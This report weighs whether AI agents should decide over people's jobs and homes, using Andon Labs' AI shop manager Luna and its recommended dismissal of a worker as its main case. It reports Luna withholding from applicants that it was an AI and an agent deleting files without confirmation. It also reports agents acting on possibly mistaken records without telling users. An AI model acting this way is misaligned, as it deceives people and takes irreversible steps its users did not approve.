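# Should AI agents be allowed to decide over people's jobs and homes before they can reliably manage money?

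## The question and the argument behind it

In August 2026 Andon Labs, an AI research company, dismissed a worker at its San Francisco shop on the recommendation of Luna, the AI system that managed the shop. The shop had made sales but no profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna had therefore helped to end someone's job when it had not yet shown that it could run a business.

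Should employers, landlords and public agencies let AI systems make decisions about people's jobs and homes before those systems can reliably manage money? The intuitive answer is no, just as nobody lets a trainee who miscounts the till fire staff. That answer combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others, and the people who reject it don't all reject the same claim.

### Agents and the authority people give them

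An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payment cards and business software. A system that drafts a letter of complaint, sends it, reads the reply and follows up on the refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the letter is not. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, similarly defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons, plans and takes actions to achieve goals. Governments are worried because agents can act. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, traces the new risks to agents' ability to change things, for instance by updating a customer database or making a payment.

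Delegating to an agent means giving it authority to recommend, decide or carry out an action. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation goes wrong for users, defines it more narrowly as transferring to a system the authority to execute tasks on someone's behalf. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind also require whoever delegates to assign responsibility, so that somebody answers for the outcome.

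The three kinds of authority are easy to run together, and most of the confusion about "AI bosses" comes from doing so.

Recommending means proposing a course of action that a person is free to reject. In Fortune, Gilman (2025) described managers who ask an AI system whether to fire someone. The manager still makes the choice, however persuasive the reply.

Deciding means settling which option goes ahead. Wikipedia offers a homely case in ClueBot, a program that hunts for vandalism. As the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) recounts, ClueBot went beyond helping contributors: it evaluated their edits and sometimes overruled them. Contributors objected, and the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and set up formal ways to challenge its judgments. (ClueBot is a far simpler thing than a 2026 agent, but the quarrel was about authority, and that part carries over.)

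Carrying out means taking the action, such as stopping someone's wages, cancelling their door pass or filing a court form. Software can do this when nobody has decided anything. An article in The Conversation describes how a man named Diallo lost his job because a previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Automated systems then began removing him, and his managers could neither explain nor overrule the process.

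Designers have begun to write these distinctions into agents' permissions. In the scheme of *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent near the bottom may analyse and propose but cannot itself do anything consequential. One level up, it may act once a human has approved, so it carries out decisions but does not make them. Above that, it acts alone within fixed limits, and at the top it may also delegate part of its authority to other agents.

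The argument does not depend on how capable the agent is. Zheng and colleagues point to workplaces, where an employee may be able to do a task and still need approval before doing it. They want companies to treat agents the same way, by assessing what an agent can do and then deciding separately what it may do, based on the harm it could cause and whether anyone could reverse it. A very capable agent may then get little authority, while a weak one may get a fair amount within a narrow task.

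The question of whether agents should decide over people's jobs and homes is about the authority to make decisions, whether or not the agent can also carry them out. An agent that only recommends formally lacks this authority, but it may have much of it in practice if the person overseeing it approves every recommendation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the user only approves an agent's consequential actions, and it lists how to keep those approvals from becoming meaningless as an open problem.

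### Two kinds of decision

A livelihood decision is one that can take away a person's job, pay, benefits or home. The clearest examples are:

- dismissing a worker;
- cutting a worker's hours;
- deactivating an account on a delivery or ride-hailing platform, which ends the courier's or driver's income from it;
- stopping a welfare benefit;
- filing for eviction, the step by which a landlord asks a court to remove a tenant.

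A money decision is one that directly spends, invests or moves the money of whoever deployed the agent, or sets their prices. Examples include ordering stock, granting refunds and placing investments.

Nearly every livelihood decision also saves somebody money, so this report classifies decisions by their direct effect. Cutting a worker's hours is a livelihood decision because it takes away part of that person's pay, even though it also lowers the employer's wage bill. A string of bad stock orders may eventually lead to job losses, but each order is a money decision because its direct effect is on the owner's account.

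Apart from whether a mistake can be undone, decisions about money differ from decisions about jobs and homes in who bears the harm. A shop owner who lets an agent order stock has chosen that risk and bears most of the loss. A worker or tenant harmed by an agent's mistake usually had no say in whether an agent would be involved.

The other is that people can grant authority over money in limited amounts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires. The cap limits the worst outcome in advance. An employer can limit an agent's authority to cut workers' hours in the same way, but a dismissal or an eviction filing has no smaller version that an agent could start with.

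### The four premises

The case against letting agents make livelihood decisions now runs as follows.

1. Livelihood decisions are harder to undo than ordinary money decisions.
2. The harder a decision is to undo, the more reliability an agent should show before anyone delegates that decision to it.
3. Agents are not yet reliable with money.
4. Nobody should presume that an agent which fails the lower bar clears the higher one.

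Therefore, agents should not yet hold livelihood decisions.

Premises 1 and 2 together set a lower bar for managing money and a higher one for deciding over livelihoods. Premise 3 puts today's agents below the lower bar, and premise 4 rules out the hope that they might clear the higher one anyway. Because premise 2 requires agents to show their reliability in advance, the conclusion follows if they haven't shown it. The words "lower" and "higher" in premise 4 make sense only if both premises 1 and 2 are in place.

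Premise 1 is a factual claim that depends partly on the word "ordinary". Tomašev and colleagues list executing a financial trade as an example of an irreversible task, along with deleting a database and sending an external email. Some money decisions are therefore also hard to undo, so the premise needs a comparison of typical cases, including who bears the burden of putting things right. Human approval does not affect that comparison. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and the practical difficulty of rolling it back, regardless of who authorised it. Approval by a judge or manager may make a wrongful eviction less likely, but it does not make the family easier to rehouse.

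Premise 2 is a claim about what people ought to do, and people who write rules for agents mostly accept something like it. The framework for agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists "high-stakes or irreversible actions" as points where a human should have to approve. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want stricter limits on irreversible tasks than on reversible ones. This general agreement among designers and officials about caution doesn't settle how much more reliability a given decision requires. It is also unclear whether "more reliability" means a higher rate of correct decisions or firmer proof of the same rate. Someone could accept the demand for firmer proof and reject the demand for a higher rate.

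Premise 3 is a factual claim whose truth can change over time. Reliability here means how consistently an agent gets decisions right over many runs, including rare cases with serious consequences, so a good average score does not establish it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) collects failures that show the gap between average test scores and dependable operation in the world, including an Air Canada system that confidently gave a customer wrong information. The gap is real, but agents are improving so fast that any assessment of them soon becomes outdated. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That figure is already out of date, and although the premise was plainly true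 at the start of 2026, it needs fresh evidence by the end of the year.

Premise 4 is probably the least secure of the four, although it looks like common sense. It treats money decisions as a lower bar and livelihood decisions as a higher one, so that a system that fails at the first will also fail at the second. That follows if both kinds of decision require the same skill, but much less so if they require different ones. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current AI systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems excel at some difficult tasks while failing at others that seem simpler. When abilities are this uneven, failure on an easier task is weak evidence of failure on a harder one.

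A modest form of the premise survives this objection. An agent that loses money may still be a good judge of people, but an employer can't presume that it is. The employer would first have to test the agent directly on dismissals and show good results.

### Three answers

Some people accept all four premises and conclude that everyone should wait until agents have proved themselves. Andon Labs took roughly this position when it opened its shop. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", which it qualified with "For now." Waiting is attractive because the two possible errors are unequal. If agents turn out to have been ready earlier, employers have lost some convenience and paid some managers' wages unnecessarily. If agents are allowed to decide before they are ready,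 people lose jobs and homes that may be hard to give back. But waiting for proof requires a test, with a passing standard set in advance. Without one, the wait has no end, and its supporters have adopted a permanent ban without arguing for it.

Others would let agents make livelihood decisions wherever the agents do no worse than human managers. They reject premise 2. In their view, a decision that is hard to undo does not call for a higher standard than human performance, because a wrongful dismissal by a human is just as hard to undo. A strong point in their favour is that refusing to delegate to an agent leaves the worker with a human manager who may be tired, biased or badly informed, or with software much cruder than an agent. The article in The Conversation attributes Diallo's trouble to the absence of AI, since the systems that removed him had no knowledge of human resources and could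 not learn what might properly lead to a dismissal.

Many supporters of parity with humans would also call premise 4 irrelevant, since an employer can compare an agent's dismissals with a manager's without looking at the accounts. A few would dispute premise 3 too. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that he did not think humans could do much better than the company's AI-run vending machine, though he called shops and cafés messier.

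Supporters of this view often cite a prediction by researchers who had put Anthropic's Claude model in charge of a small shop. As Perrigo reported in TIME, they wrote that AI "won't have to be perfect to be adopted" and would need only to compete with human performance at a lower cost. This is very likely a correct forecast of what companies will do, but it does not show that they would be right to do it, especially since the employer saves money while the staff bear the effects of the AI's mistakes.

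The remaining answer is never, however capable agents become. Its supporters can grant that livelihood decisions are hard to undo and that agents are bad with money, and they welcome the conclusion except for the word "yet". Like the parity camp, they reject premise 2, but for the opposite reason. Under premise 2, enough reliability would eventually earn an agent the authority to decide. On the "never" view, no amount is enough, because a person about to lose a job or a home has a claim to a decision by another person, who can hear an appeal for mercy and has to answer for the result.

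Published statements tend to stop short of the view that AI agents should never be allowed to decide over people's jobs and homes. *From Hire to Fire*, an article on the University of Miami business law review's website, argues that AI should remain a tool for decision support and not "an unchecked decision-maker", which rules out unsupervised decisions but not recommendations. The "No Robo Bosses" Act, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would require human oversight when employers promote, demote, discipline or fire people, according to Fortune (2025). Tomašev and colleagues come closer to "never". They write that fully autonomous agents would have to be trusted with moral decisions and that people may never choose to permit this. But their reason is that contemporary agents severely lack the capacity for such decisions. Better agents could in principle remove that reason, so the case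 for "never" needs one that would hold however much agents improved.

Suppose careful tests showed that an agent made half as many wrongful dismissals as human managers do. Supporters of parity would let employers use it at once, arguing that with every month of delay more people wrongly lose their jobs. Those who would wait would ask whether the tests had covered rare cases that do serious harm, and would change their minds if they had. Those who say never would still refuse, and would have to justify the additional wrongful dismissals by human managers to the workers affected.

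## A dismissal recommended by an AI store manager

Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to find out where they fail. In *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backed it, the company describes its goal as organisations "without humans in the loop", meaning that nobody has to approve what the agent does. It calls the safety that humans in the loop provide "a mirage". At its San Francisco shop, however, the company's staff made the decision to dismiss a worker and carried it out. Luna, the shop's AI manager, had recommended the dismissal only after the staff pressed it twice.

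### The shop and its manager

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of the city. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web, Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Moneywise reports that customers pick up an old-fashioned receiver and tell Luna what they are buying, and Luna totals the purchase on an iPad.

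*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists pricing, stock orders and staff schedules among the dozens of decisions Luna makes each day, most without involving a human. In one week Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' schedules, all without prior approval. An agent that sets staff schedules can make decisions about people's livelihoods without dismissing anyone.

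At Andon Market, the employment contract limits that danger. Andon Labs itself employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, according to Fortune (2026). At the launch, the company promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone. A reader on Hacker News objected that livelihoods would depend on it if Luna could fire people without humans vetting its decisions. The objection is sound, because guaranteed pay protects workers only while they have the job. In a dismissal, the promise depends entirely on the vetting.

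Luna had more freedom in hiring. It advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. Applicants probably would react that way, which is why they would want to know.

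### From the handbook to the dismissal

Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Since only six shifts began on time, the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift, and a warning was probably due by then.

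Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, according to the Japanese site TechFeed's summary of an article by the news site The Decoder. Six was already twice the number in the rule, so poor record-keeping can't explain the delay. Once, when the worker was on shift alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. At one point Luna told the worker not to worry too much about lateness, according to *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

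*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes two other incidents besides the worker's lateness. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the worker announced a trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Andon Labs attributed the long inaction to the handbook having "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the software around it saves a note and later includes it in the model's input. The handbook still existed, since Luna found it once somebody told it to look. Until then, Luna managed the worker without consulting the rules it had written for that purpose.

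The company's staff eventually stepped in and told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The first instruction was neutral, but the word "really" in the second hinted that the employee was not the right fit.

Luna found the rule but proposed only a warning. (TechFeed describes the warning as verbal, and 凤凰网 describes it as written.) A staff member then pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

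People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and decided to dismiss the employee. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it. Barmann attributes more of the process to Luna, including telling the other employees.

Luna recommended dismissal, but Andon's staff made the choice between dismissal and a two-week plan, and acted on it. Andon therefore overstated Luna's role when it announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee, although it admitted in the same post that "we had to remind her to act". Before the staff stepped in, however, nobody else was looking at the attendance record, so Luna alone decided whether the worker faced any consequences, and it imposed none.

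The review was also not fully independent, because the staff had raised the question, hinted at an answer and pushed back when Luna proposed something milder. They could still catch an invented late arrival or a misread rule, but they were poorly placed to notice if pushing Luna had been a mistake. According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs has said that its human managers step in only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Keeping on an unpunctual worker is neither, yet they stepped in and made the outcome harsher, whereas people usually expect human oversight to make it milder.

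The worker may have kept the job longer because the manager, Luna, was an AI. Petersson, the company's co-founder, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the person much earlier. The worker still had reason to complain, because Luna said not to worry about lateness and the shop then dismissed them for it, which gave them no fair chance to change. It would have been stricter but kinder to warn the worker by the ninth shift.

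### Two disputed facts

Reports differ on how many warnings the worker received. The Next Web describes months of progressive warnings and extra training, while Ynet mentions one formal warning. Goryachev, a business writer, says Luna let every late arrival pass without a warning. The best evidence is the staff member's message to Luna, because it contributed to the decision. It mentions several formal conversations and a written warning, so the worker had very likely received at least one written warning, which Luna did not take into account in its first proposal. Goryachev may be describing an earlier stage, since Andon Labs had previously reported a long run of late arrivals without any warnings.

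The reports also disagree about which of Anthropic's Claude models Luna was running on. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. Luna probably used both at different times. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that it ran on Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April, and the most detailed accounts of the dismissal give Opus 4.8. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the shop's screen listed a third model, Claude Fable 5.2.

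"Luna" is the name of a role that three different models appear to have filled within eight months. The model that recommended the dismissal may not have been the one that wrote the handbook. If so, "forgot" is misleading, because the software had never shown the newer model the rule. An owner who upgrades the model keeps the agent's name and files, but the old model's track record, good or bad, does not carry over to the new one.

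### Replaying the decision

Andon Labs reran the scenario three times with each of seven AI models to check whether another model, or the same one on another day, would give the same advice. Four models recommended dismissal in all three runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The other two each recommended it in one or two runs, which puts the total at 14 to 16 out of 21.

Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal with probability *p* each time will do so three times in a row with probability *p*³, which is one in eight for *p* = 0.5 and about 5% for *p* = 0.37. Three recommendations out of three are therefore good evidence against a rate much below 37%, but they don't distinguish a model that nearly always recommends dismissal from one that does so 60% of the time. Similarly, a model that never recommended dismissal in three runs might still do so in more than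 half of all cases.

The table as a whole is a little more informative. If all seven models had the same rate, results at least this uneven would occur only about 1% to 5% of the time, again depending on the two mixed models. So the models probably differ, which matters to a worker whose employer has picked one of them for its price. The sample is too small to do more than guess how much they differ or how they would rank.

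Andon Labs went further and concluded that the most advanced models would have reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones would have hesitated. That may be true, but four of the seven models reached the maximum and can't be ranked against one another, so the trend depends on the other three.

A follow-up test of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gives the idea some support. An X user predicted that GPT-4o would not fire the worker, and when Andon Labs tested it, it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. Because the prediction came before the test, it deserves more weight than a pattern noticed afterwards. But a 20% rate requires only five runs, and if the company ran no more than that, one dismissal would be compatible with a true rate above 60%.

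TechFeed connects GPT-4o's leniency with its reputation for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but grants that the test can't prove the link. Sycophancy would explain the leniency only if it was directed at the worker. If the replay included the messages from Andon's staff, sycophancy toward them would have led the model to follow their hint and recommend dismissal.

More runs would narrow all these ranges but would not fix the test's main weakness, which is that every run concerned the same worker. Most managers would consider 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, along with misuse of the company card, a strong case for dismissal. A program that recommended dismissal for everybody would have scored 21 out of 21. To test whether a model can judge such cases, the company would also need files in which dismissal is wrong, such as one where the worker has a medical reason for being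 late or one where the attendance log includes someone else's absences.

The replays also start too late to capture what went wrong in the shop. They begin with someone asking Luna about the worker, but most of the failure came earlier, during the weeks or months when Luna didn't raise the question on its own.

### Hiring a replacement and approving leave

Luna then looked for a replacement and was lenient again. Barmann describes Luna's preferred candidate as possibly underqualified, and the person had already missed the first interview. Luna recommended hiring them anyway. Andon Labs replayed this decision 21 times across its set of models, and all 21 runs recommended hiring the candidate. The models treated the candidate's frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience.

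The company next reminded the models of how the dismissed worker had behaved. In 18 of the 21 runs, the model then chose to check references before hiring. In the shop, Luna could not reach any of the candidate's referees. It still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. The candidate was turned down only after Andon Labs required at least one checked reference and nobody could supply one.

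The first of these results is firmer than the dismissal results because all 21 runs agreed, but the later ones are more troubling. Wanting references and then hiring without them is worse than not asking, because the check has become a formality. The trial shift did produce some evidence, though, and many human managers have hired on less. The runs again concern a single candidate, so they can't show how often the models would reject a good one.

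Mona, another Andon Labs agent, was lenient too. It runs a café in Stockholm, and the company gave it a lease, a budget and full operational authority, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In an earlier post on its AI bosses, Andon Labs reported that Luna and Mona had together approved all 26 leave requests they received and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

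A worker might reasonably prefer such a boss, and approving 26 requests out of 26 is not in itself a fault, since all of them may have been reasonable. But an agent that approves every request can also hurt the workers who make them. Luna once approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California labour law, which can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have been responsible for any violation.

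In both the dismissal and the hiring, Luna's advice began lenient and changed when a human intervened. Luna may have been responding sensibly to new information, since the staff member who mentioned the written warning had supplied a relevant fact. Or Luna may have tended to follow whatever the latest message suggested. Replaying the case could help distinguish these explanations, with the models given the same file and facts but asked whether the worker deserves another chance. If the recommendation flips, whoever writes the prompt has the real power over the job, and a manager who wants somebody gone could use the agent to make a personal decision look impartial.

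Petersson is worried about later models. He told the business magazine Inc., in an article reprinted by The Star, that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. He has also said that Luna showed no such ruthlessness, but later models may differ, which is a reason not to take much comfort from Luna's mildness. Luna was also mild partly because it had lost a handbook, so a better memory alone would make it stricter.

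### The shop's money

The shop started with $100,000 in April 2026 and had $61,186 left in August, so its balance fell by roughly $9,000 a month. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats the losses as harm that Luna's decisions directly caused, but the balance alone can't show what caused them.

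Rent and wages make it hard to judge Luna's management from the fall in its balance. Andon Labs chose the premises, signed the lease and guaranteed the staff's pay, so even a perfect manager would have faced the same bills. Fortune reported that Luna had hired two full-time workers. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $6,900 a month before any rent or payroll tax. If the company charges wages and rent to Luna's budget, those two costs could explain the entire $38,814 fall, even if Luna made no bad decisions. If it pays them separately, the fall equals what Luna spent on fitting out the shop, stock and other purchases, minus its takings, and some of that stock is still on the shelves.

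New shops commonly lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs has said it never expected a profit from this one. Judging Luna fairly would require comparing its sales and margins with those of a human manager who had the same premises, staff and budget, and nobody has done that.

Individual mistakes are more informative than the balance. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It also bought too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg Government's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of similar mistakes by Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for such purchases. None of these orders can have cost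 much, and a human would be unlikely to make them twice.

Lost sales probably matter more, because rent and wages do not explain them. John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the psychiatry division at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs at the San Francisco shop in June. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it. They then exchanged emails with the shop for about two weeks, during which payment links failed, instructions contradicted one another and Luna sometimes did not answer. The mugs arrived broken.

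Luna also made basic staffing mistakes. It failed to arrange staff for the shop's second day and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise adds that Luna once scheduled an Andon Labs employee for an early Sunday morning when that person was not due to work. As with the lost handbook, Luna could draw up a rota or a rule and then fail to use it at the right time. This is some evidence that poor memory over weeks harms both its money decisions and its handling of staff.

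More recent evidence on the store's finances is limited. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a September article from the local news site SFGATE, has a headline reporting no customers and money disappearing fast, but one visit is a poor measure of trade. A KQED photograph from December shows $26,247.21 on a green button on the shop's screen, with no label explaining the sum.

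The $26,247.21 on the customer screen may be the remaining balance. If so, the shop lost a further $34,939 between August and the start of December, around $10,000 a month. That would be a bigger decline than the comparison with the earlier $9,000 suggests, because the earlier losses included the costs of opening the shop, which should not have recurred. But the figure could equally be the shop's total sales over eight months. Until Andon Labs says which it is, it should not count as proof that the losses have continued.

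### A colleague's view

Pirate Wires visited the shop in the days after the announcement and spoke to a part-time employee who had worked there since it opened on 1 April. He called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor. The dismissal did not unsettle him because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with.

This is one man's opinion of a colleague he did not like, and he still works for the company that dismissed the colleague. Andon Labs has not named the dismissed worker, who might tell the story differently and might begin with the advice not to worry about being late.

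Luna's failure to run the shop profitably did bother the remaining employee. Andon's staff can reject a dismissal that Luna recommends, but he would still lose his job if the shop couldn't cover its costs and the company closed it.

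## Which decisions can be undone, and for whom

Premise 1 is that decisions about jobs and homes are harder to undo than ordinary money decisions. If undoing a decision only means taking the opposite step, the premise looks false, because Andon Labs could rehire the worker it dismissed, just as Luna could sell the 999 toilet seat covers it didn't need. Testing the premise requires a stricter meaning of "undo" and evidence about what people get back after a dismissal or an eviction.

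### Getting back to an earlier state

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) took up the question with the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward depends only on the box. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also have to think of the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues called such damage a side effect and looked for a general way to discourage it.

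Penalising every change to the room does not work, as they pointed out, because the robot would then try to stop people from changing things too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed the problem with a toy sushi restaurant in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent that loses points when the starting state becomes unreachable takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

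They also gave "undo" an exact meaning. A state is a complete description of how things stand, and its reachability is a number between 0 and 1. The present state has a reachability of 1. For any other state, the number shrinks by a fixed factor for every step needed to get there, and it is 0 if no sequence of actions leads there. With a factor of 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. An action is irreversible if, after it, the reachability of the state before it is 0.

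Under this measure alone, the score can't get any worse after one irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which compares how reachable each possible state is after the action with how reachable it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, with any gain counted as zero. Each additional broken vase puts more states out of reach and so raises the penalty. Applied to a workplace, relative reachability would give a larger penalty for dismissing someone whose visa depends on the job than for dismissing someone with another job offer, even though the employer fills in the same form.

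The penalty discourages irreversible actions but does not forbid them outright, because some tasks require them. A cook can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and some dismissals are also necessary even though they can't be undone.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured an agent's side effects using goals instead of the states that Krakovna and colleagues had used. The agent has a main goal and a list of other goals that it might have had. For each of the other goals, it compares how well it could pursue that goal after the action with how well it could after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences, scales the sum, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its reward. A designer who doubts that the main goal is right sets λ higher. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid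 side effects that nobody had described to it.

This comes closer to what people fear about losing a job, which is mostly that other things, such as paying the rent, become harder. But both measures count what the *agent* can still bring about. If a shop agent dismisses a cashier and can hire an equally good one next week, it keeps nearly all of its options, while the cashier may have lost most of theirs. A measure suited to decisions about livelihoods would have to count the options of the person affected.

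Judging whether a decision can be undone also requires separating the size of a harm from its permanence, as *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) does. A month's unpaid wages can be a disaster even if the employer later puts it right in full, while a scratch on a table is trivial but permanent. The paper counts a harm as reversible if outside intervention can undo it. By that definition, a dismissal might be reversible even if the employer refuses to reverse it, because a court could.

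### From toy worlds to business software

An agent in a simulation can go back a step. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reported that learning agents with this kind of rollback had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two test environments. Agents with email accounts and payment cards can't roll back their actions this way, and researchers have recently begun to sort such actions by what can be done about them afterwards.

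In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) divide an agent's actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as reading a file. Others have an exact inverse. A third class, which they call compensable, has no inverse but allows a tolerable repair, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. For the rest, no repair exists or it would cost too much. Their examples of this last class include a settled financial transaction, so by their account money can't always be recovered. They also argue that better planning can't help once the action has happened, so even a more capable agent can't unsend an email.

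*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible each action is from 0 to 1 instead of sorting actions into classes. An action that can be exactly undone scores near 1, one that can only be compensated for loses points for whatever the repair doesn't fix, and a chain of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. People set these scores by hand in advance, and the software blocks any action that scores below 0.80. This improved agents' average results in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task area, and stronger agents often did worse, so this kind of caution can leave work unfinished.

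The most useful test for dismissals comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, although they wrote it for software tools. Exact restoration, they say, has three requirements:

- a full record of how things stood before;
- someone who already has the authority to put things back without asking anybody else;
- no outsider who has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

A mistyped stock quantity that somebody corrects before the order goes out meets all three conditions. A dismissal can easily meet the first, since personnel files exist, but fail the other two.

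Waghmare and Sufi also found that undoing a change can harm third parties. When they restored an old copy of a file, they erased the edits a colleague had made since. Employers have the same problem if they have already filled a dismissed worker's post, because giving the job back may mean taking it from the replacement.

Even for software, people disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and most of the others were stricter. The ratings differed partly over whether to assume that an outsider might have seen the change, which is also the hard part of judging whether a dismissal can be undone.

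Labelling an action as reversible can do damage. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to carry out requests that might concern the wrong record, such as cancelling the reservation of one of two people with the same name. When 13 earlier models got a tool for restoring whatever they had changed, those that had held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted despite a sign that a second record existed, and 11 of these told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. In the main experiment, where the action was irreversible, the newest Claude and GPT models looked up the second record when given the same sign and never acted. Still, an employer who tells an agent that dismissals are reversible because there's an appeals procedure may get more dismissals.

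AI agents do not always ask for confirmation before taking an action that cannot be undone. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Flash, an older Google model, followed an instruction to permanently delete everything in a documents folder. It did not ask for confirmation and also deleted the archive it had just made.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that ordinary cost-benefit calculations leave out a drawback of irreversible decisions. A government that keeps a forest can still clear it for farmland next year, but it can't get the forest back that soon after clearing it. If somebody may discover in the meantime how valuable the forest is, keeping it has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

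The case for delay requires an uncertain outcome, an irreversible decision, and the prospect of learning more by waiting. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain that the original result covers all-or-nothing choices and can favour delay even when delay has disadvantages. They argue that it also holds for most choices of degree. Dismissing a worker is an all-or-nothing choice, the kind the original result covers.

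Suppose an employer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a worker has been stealing. Dismissing a thief brings a gain of 1,000, and dismissing an innocent worker causes a loss of 3,000, adding up the effects on everybody. Dismissing now is then worth

0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200.

That is more than nothing, so an employer who can only choose between dismissing the worker today and keeping them for good should dismiss. But suppose that an investigation would take a month, cost 150 and reveal the truth. The employer would then dismiss only a thief, and waiting is worth

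0.8 × 1,000 − 150 = 650.

Waiting a month costs the employer 150 and avoids an expected loss of 600, for an expected gain of 450. It remains the better choice until the delay costs 600. If the month revealed nothing, the employer would face the same decision and be 150 poorer. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, also makes the point that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

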